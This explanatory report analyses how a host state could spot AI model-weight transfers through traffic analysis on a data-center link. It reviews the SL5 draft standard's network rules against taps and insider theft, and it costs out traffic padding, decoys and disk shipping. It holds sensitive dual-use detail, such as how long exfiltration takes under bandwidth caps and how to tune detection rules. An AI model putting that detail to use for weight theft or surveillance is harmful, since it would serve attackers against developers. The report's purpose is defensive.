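Suppose a state writes a rule that flags any large one-way transfer of a plausible size that doesn't match a known backup schedule. It applies the rule for 90 days to a link into a cloud company's data center. All of the inputs are assumptions:

- The link carries 20 other bulk transfers a day, or 1,800 in total.
- Two transfers are the weights of new models.
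- The rule flags 90% of weight transfers.
- It also flags 5% of the others.

The expected result is:

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 correct alarms

1,800 × 0.05 = 90 false alarms

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 90) ≈ 2%

About one alarm in 50 would be correct. This share depends heavily on how much other traffic the link carries. If the site served a single AI developer and received only one other bulk transfer a day, there would be 4.5 false alarms, and 29% of alarms would be correct. The large AI campuses in the Gulf may be closer to this case than to an ordinary cloud region.

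A known launch date helps the state find a weight transfer because it can search a shorter period. Debian's *Certificate problem =?= package integrity problem?* (2016), a mailing-list message, makes the same point about software, noting that if a computer contacts the security server the day after an update appears, an observer can guess what it downloaded. If the state searches only the three days before a launch, and one weight transfer took place in that time, it has to distinguish that transfer from 60 others on the busy link instead of 1,800.

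By then the launch is public, so the state has learned little about that model. But it can use what it found to improve the rule for the next one. After several launches it might know which addresses send the weights, at what hour, and how many sites receive a file of the same size. If that cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% without missing more weight transfers, the alarms would be right this often:

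| Period and rule | Busy cloud link, 20 other transfers a day | AI campus, 1 other transfer a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, first rule | 2% | 29% |
| 90 days, improved rule | 17% | 80% |
| 3 days before a known launch, first rule | 23% | 86% |
| 3 days before a known launch, improved rule | 75% | 98% |

Watching for longer without learning anything wouldn't raise these percentages, because correct and false alarms would increase in the same proportion. The developer could spoil the improved rule, perhaps unintentionally, by changing its addresses or schedule.

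The detection rates are guesses because no published experiment appears to have identified weight transfers on a carrier's link. The nearest work concerns different traffic. Jiang and colleagues recognized training jobs from records inside a data center, where the same chips exchange data repeatedly, whereas a weight transfer may happen only once. Pouryousef and colleagues could still recognize the task of a group of AI agents after removing packet sizes and total volume from the data, because the pattern of pauses and bursts was enough to identify it. A long file copy has much less structure of that kind. A fair test would mix weight transfers with backups and datasets of the same size on a long-distance link and count how often they were misidentified.

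### A recording is not a working model

A state that recorded the whole transfer would have 6 terabytes of ciphertext. To read it, the state would still need the encryption keys, or a way to break the key exchange years later. A tap on one fiber might also miss some of the files, because parallel connections can take different routes.

A recorded difference between two versions of a model is even less useful on its own, because the receiving software needs the earlier version to reconstruct the new one. A state that had already stolen one full copy could use decrypted differences to keep it up to date, so a developer has good reason to change its keys after any suspected theft.

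Running decrypted weights also requires the model's configuration and its tokenizer, the component that turns text into tokens. Fireworks AI includes both with each full copy. An unusual model also needs software written for its structure, and serving a model of this size takes expensive hardware, something like Lucid Computing's 72-chip rack. A government with a capable domestic AI company could probably get the software working, and a Gulf state that hosts American data centers may already own suitable chips. The encryption would be the main obstacle for such a state.

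## The SL5 draft standard and the cost of hiding traffic volume

The most ambitious public plan for protecting AI models from states is a draft standard called SL5 (Security Level 5). Its network rules would make a developer's traffic very hard to read and keep most transfers of model weights off the cables, but they don't require anyone to hide how much traffic a link carries. An operator can hide the volume with traffic padding, which means sending dummy data whenever there isn't enough real data to keep the rate constant. Depending on the link, padding can be very expensive or cost almost nothing.

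RAND, an American research organization, defined five security levels for AI developers in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest level, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of published research. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI are thanked for contributing, but this doesn't imply endorsement.

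The draft is voluntary, and most developers are far from meeting it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading labs were finishing level 2 or settling into level 3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders.

### What the network rules do against a tap

The draft describes a network that has no connection to the internet but can span several sites joined by encrypted links. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", the only places where machines may work directly with the weights of a covered model (one the developer has decided needs SL5 protection). Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network link may directly connect two enclaves.

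The draft requires every link between sites to pass through two encryptors from different manufacturers, with the second encrypting the output of the first. A state with a tap then has to defeat both. This would have helped customers of Juniper's altered firewalls, because another company's device would still have protected their traffic. But the draft doesn't require the two devices to use different mathematics. If both use elliptic curves to agree on keys, a single weakness in that method could defeat both.

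Both encryptors must also be validated under FIPS 140-3, a US government program, at Level 3 or higher. Independent laboratories test whether the device implements approved encryption correctly and resists tampering. Level 3 devices are typically built to erase their keys if someone opens the case, which is useful when the device is on a host state's territory. Government contractors can get devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, and Thiergart and colleagues think these may be preferable.

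The limit on outbound bandwidth is mainly a defense against theft from inside. Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed. The draft leaves the actual limit open. If a developer wanted the theft of a six-terabyte model to take a year, the limit would be:

48 trillion bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.5 megabits per second

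A thief who compressed the weights from 8 bits to 4 before sending them would need only six months, so the developer should base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing. The limit would not stop small secrets from getting out. RAND points out in a later report that insights about algorithms can leak through low-bandwidth channels, including conversations and visible screens.

Such a low limit would also prevent a large campus from serving the public. At four bytes per token, 1.5 megabits per second is enough for about 48,000 tokens a second, roughly the output of 760 chips at the rate implied by Scher and Thiergart's figures. A campus with 100,000 chips would need 200 megabits per second for its text alone, and a thief could use that capacity to take the model in under three days. The draft avoids this conflict by covering only development, training and internal use. A Gulf campus built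 to answer users' questions couldn't run a covered model under these rules, though it could run the developer's less sensitive ones.

Traffic that leaves an enclave's secure area must travel in hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. The conduit would protect the short cables between buildings or rooms, including the one between a router and an optical terminal, where a landlord could insert a splitter. It isn't practical for a carrier's long-distance route.

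| Rule in the draft | Effect against a tap | Effect against theft from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Two encryptors from different suppliers | Contents stay secret if one device is flawed | None if the thief copies data before encryption |
| Validated encryption modules | Fewer errors to exploit | Keys are harder to extract from the device |
| Each enclave in one facility | No direct link between enclaves to tap | Fewer people and machines can reach each copy |
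| Limit on outbound bandwidth | No large weight transfer to record | Theft over the network takes too long |
| Encrypted disks for larger transfers | The cable carries nothing | A thief can take the disk, but needs the key |
| Hardened conduit | Short cables are hard to tap unnoticed | Staff and landlords can't easily reach the cables |

### The open question about long-distance links

Thiergart and colleagues list three main open questions in the draft. One is whether long-distance links "can be adequately secured against nation-state adversaries", even with several validated encryptors in series. They ask for outside analysis but don't explain which attack worries them most.

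A passive tap would record only data encrypted twice, so it is probably not the main problem. But a state could also use the link to get into the network, by attacking the encryptors through it, tampering with them before delivery, or entering the building where one of them stands. Using two encryptors also makes the link less reliable. If each were out of service 0.1% of the time, and the link stopped whenever either one failed, the link would be down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours with one encryptor. An appendix to the draft lists backup arrangements for such encryptors as another unsolved problem.

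Under the SL5 draft standard as written, when training spans several sites, any exchange of updates too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted disks. The draft standard acknowledges that this could make multi-site training infeasible. The only alternative it gives, as a "speculative example", is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day by courier.

Disks could easily hold the updates, since a full update for a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight is 500 gigabytes, which fits on a phone-sized drive. But with ten-second steps, a site would train for 8,640 steps between daily exchanges, 17 times the interval at which researchers had already seen results get worse on a model with 1.1 billion weights. Reinforcement learning might tolerate long gaps better, or use much longer steps, but the draft offers no evidence that it would. Microsoft's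 Fairwater sites, which exchange training data over fiber, couldn't train a covered model that way under these rules.

### Traffic analysis in the draft

Section 3.9 of the draft, on protecting communications, mentions "traffic profile analysis" only as a way for the developer to detect theft by analyzing its own traffic. Neither that section nor the appendix of open questions has a rule on hiding traffic volume or timing from an outside observer. The draft builds on NIST's catalog of security controls and adopts the controls on encryption, SC-8(1), and hardened conduit, SC-8(5), but not the one on concealing communication patterns, SC-8(4).

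Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, and later versions are expected to add many more, so the omission of padding doesn't mean it was rejected. But leasing enough capacity to keep a link full, and buying encryptors that are fast enough to fill it, can also take a long time, which is a good case for considering padding in the next version.

Any rule on padding would have to allow for the developer's own monitoring. A padded link looks the same to the developer, as well as to the host state, whether it carries ordinary work, dummy data or stolen weights. The developer therefore needs to measure and limit the real traffic before it reaches the padding device.

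### Three ways to send at a constant rate

Hopps, in *RFC 9347*, specifies a method for IPsec called IP-TFS. The gateway sends packets of one fixed size at a fixed rate. It fills them with whatever data is waiting, splitting and combining the original packets as needed, and adds padding only when it runs out. In one of Hopps's examples, five packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes fit into four outer packets with room for 1,400 bytes each:

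4 × 1,400 − 4,800 = 800 bytes of padding

The older IPsec method could put only one original packet in each outer packet. For a 40-byte packet inside a 1,500-byte one, the overhead was 3,515%. With IP-TFS it is 4.02%, or 0.65% with 9,000-byte outer packets, as long as there is enough real data to fill them. An observer also can no longer use the visible sequence number, because it rises at the same rate whatever the tunnel carries.

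Hopps allows a strictly constant rate only if the user fully controls the path, since a tunnel that never slows down could crowd out other people's traffic. Dark fiber meets the purpose of that rule, and a leased channel with guaranteed capacity probably does too. On an ordinary internet connection, the gateway must slow down when the network is congested. The observer can see these changes, but they reveal little unless the developer's own transfers cause the congestion. IP-TFS is therefore especially valuable on a backup route through a carrier's routers, where optical-layer encryption can't cover the traffic.

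Software support is incomplete. *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, a manual page for the widely used IPsec program strongSwan, explains that the Linux kernel can combine and split packets in the new format but doesn't yet send them at a constant rate or pad the small ones. If the other gateway doesn't support the format, the connection automatically falls back to ordinary IPsec. An administrator could turn on the "iptfs" setting and reasonably but wrongly believe that the link was hiding its traffic volume.

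The Ethernet version is IEEE's *802.1AEdk* (2023), an amendment to MACsec. Seaman's *MAC Privacy protection* (2022) describes its intended users as people facing "highly motivated adversaries with considerable resources", usually on fixed links with guaranteed bandwidth, which fits a developer in a host state. The amendment offers two levels of protection. A "privacy frame" hides the original addresses and can round up the frame's size, but it leaves at about the same moment as the original would have, so bursts remain visible. A "privacy channel" also hides bursts by sending fixed-size frames at regular intervals. According to Fedyk and Seaman, the operator chooses one of the two, or neither, for each priority class of traffic. An operator who exempted urgent traffic to avoid delay would leave its addresses, frame sizes and timing visible.

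Optical-layer encryption also hides traffic volume, because the equipment sends a constant stream anyway. Banz (2024), in *Can you afford to operate your optical network without Layer 1 encryption*, reports that it has zero overhead and adds nanoseconds of delay. Banz works for a company that sells such equipment, but the overhead figure follows from how optical frames work. The operator still needs a line that carries the encrypted stream unchanged.

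Operators without such a line can pad traffic on switches instead. In *ditto*, Meier, Lenders and Vanbever (2022) programmed a commercial switch to send packets in a repeating pattern of sizes, for example 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. An 800-byte packet waits for the next 1,000-byte slot and gets 200 bytes of padding. If no real packet is waiting, the switch sends a dummy. On a 100-gigabit link, the system handled up to 70 gigabits per second of real traffic without noticeable harm to performance. According to Meier, it slows traffic above that load but still hides it.

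Most private long-distance networks run below 60% of capacity, so 70% of capacity would be enough for them. Google and Microsoft fill some of their networks almost completely, and for these Meier and colleagues suggest protecting only the half of the traffic that isn't background traffic. An AI developer worried about weight transfers would need to protect the background traffic instead, because it consists largely of bulk copies between data centers.

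### What a full link costs

A 400-gigabit link kept full all day carries, in each direction:

400 billion bits per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 8 = 4.32 petabytes

Dummy data keeps the total traffic the same whether the real load is 4 petabytes or 4 gigabytes. Its cost depends on how the operator pays for the link. On dark fiber or a leased wavelength, the dummy data is nearly free because the price is fixed and the equipment sends light all day anyway. On a service that charges by volume, at an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte, the total traffic in one direction would cost $86,400 a day, or about $31.5 million a year.

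The less obvious drawback of padding is that traffic outside the tunnel can't use its spare capacity. A company normally lets several kinds of traffic share a link and relies on their peaks coming at different times. These can still share a padded tunnel, but it must be big enough for their combined peak.

A constant rate doesn't have to be a high one. Take a site with a steady 20 gigabits per second of user traffic that occasionally receives a six-terabyte model. The weights travel in whatever capacity the users leave free:

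| Constant rate | Total carried per day | Dummy data on a day without weights | Time to move 6 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 gigabits per second | 324 terabytes | 108 terabytes | 80 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 1.08 petabytes | 864 terabytes | 10 minutes |
| 400 gigabits per second | 4.32 petabytes | 4.10 petabytes | 2.1 minutes |

If the developer can wait 80 minutes for a new model, it can hide the transfer with about a fortieth of the dummy data that the full link would need. Training methods that send data at a steady rate also fit in a small tunnel. The Decoupled DiLoCo run in the earlier example averaged 17 gigabits per second, which would fill 85% of a constant 20-gigabit tunnel, while exchanging full gradients at every step would need 1,600 gigabits per second.

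*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) proposes a compromise in which the sending rate loosely follows the real load. At short, regular intervals, the system measures how much data is waiting, adds random noise to that number and sends the resulting amount, making up any shortfall with dummy data. This puts a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn per interval, although the leaks add up over a long transfer. The method suits secrets that change the traffic only slightly, such as which video someone is watching. Hiding whether a 400-gigabit link was idle or sending a model would require noise about as large as the link's whole capacity, which would eliminate most of the bandwidth savings. This is an inference from how the method works, since the paper's tests covered video streaming and a web service.

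### Cheaper measures

A developer that doesn't want to pay for constant traffic can still spoil the pattern that a host state looks for.

**Scheduled transfers.** The developer sends six terabytes at two o'clock every night, using dummy data when there is no new model. The host learns that the slot exists but not which nights carry a real model. Over a year this comes to 2.19 petabytes, as much as the 400-gigabit link can carry in about 12 hours. A new model may have to wait up to a day. If it is larger than the slot, the developer has to split it over several nights, because a larger transfer would reveal it.

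Sending the weights at a limited rate removes the burst of traffic and requires only more time. The extra volume remains, so an observer who adds up a day's traffic on a quiet link may notice it.

**Decoys.** The developer can send fake transfers at random times. In the earlier example of an AI campus watched for 90 days, a state with an improved detection rule had two real weight transfers to find, and 80% of its alarms were right. Suppose the developer adds 20 decoys that trigger the rule just as often as the real ones:

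1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 0.45 + 18) ≈ 9%

The decoys total 120 terabytes, or 40 minutes of traffic at the link's full capacity, but they have to be convincing. Sabzi and colleagues warn that modern classifiers have become good at filtering out noise. A state could also compare its old alarms with later launches to work out which ones were caused by decoys.

*Heimdallr* (2025), a study of the traffic that manages links between a company's sites, discusses spreading that traffic over many networks so that no observer collects enough of it. This works against a transit country like Egypt but does little against the host state, because every route begins at the same campus, where the host can watch them all. Sabzi and colleagues also consider it inadequate against an observer who sees much of the network.

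A courier can carry six terabytes on a single drive. Nothing then crosses the cable, so a tap has no transfer to measure and no key exchange to record. The disk's key has to travel separately by a safe route. The courier also has to go through the host state's customs, where officials could copy, delay or keep the encrypted drive. They might infer from the passenger list alone that something important was arriving. Shipping is manageable for a few releases a year, but not for updates after every training step.

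| Measure | What it hides | What it costs | What the host still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate on the whole link | Size and timing of everything | Dedicated capacity, or millions of dollars a year if charged by volume | The line's speed and any upgrades |
| Scheduled transfers | Which nights carry a new model | Up to a day's wait, some dummy data | The slot and its size |
| Rate limits | The burst | Slower transfers | Higher daily volume |
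| Decoys | Which transfers are real | A small amount of dummy data, some planning | Every transfer, real or fake |
| Route choice | Some traffic from transit states | Extra routes, sometimes more delay | Everything leaving the campus |
| Shipping disks | The transfer, from anyone on the cable | A day or more, couriers, risk of seizure | People and equipment crossing the border |

### Whether padding is excessive

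For most operators, a full padded link would be a poor use of money. IEEE's *MAC Privacy protection*, the proposal that led to the Ethernet amendment, acknowledges that hiding traffic this way is "clearly not a free lunch". On a busy cloud link, most of the alarms a state drew from traffic volume would be false, and a correct one would give it only a few days' warning of a launch or a rough guess at a model's size. A host state may learn as much from the site's electricity use or its chip imports. A developer still working on level 3 has more urgent problems that padding does not address, such as stolen passwords and dishonest employees.

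The sites most likely to need padding are also the ones where it is cheapest. A large overseas campus with a single AI developer has few other bulk transfers to hide the developer's traffic among, but it is also likely to lease wavelengths or dark fiber at a fixed price. In that case, the main extra expense of optical-layer encryption is the terminals.

The objection is right about shared or metered links, where a nightly transfer slot and a few decoy transfers would remove most of what the host could learn about releases. It is much weaker for a developer about to order equipment for its own fiber. Choosing terminals that encrypt the whole stream costs little at that stage. Replacing them later means buying the equipment twice, and the host will have recorded the traffic pattern in the meantime.
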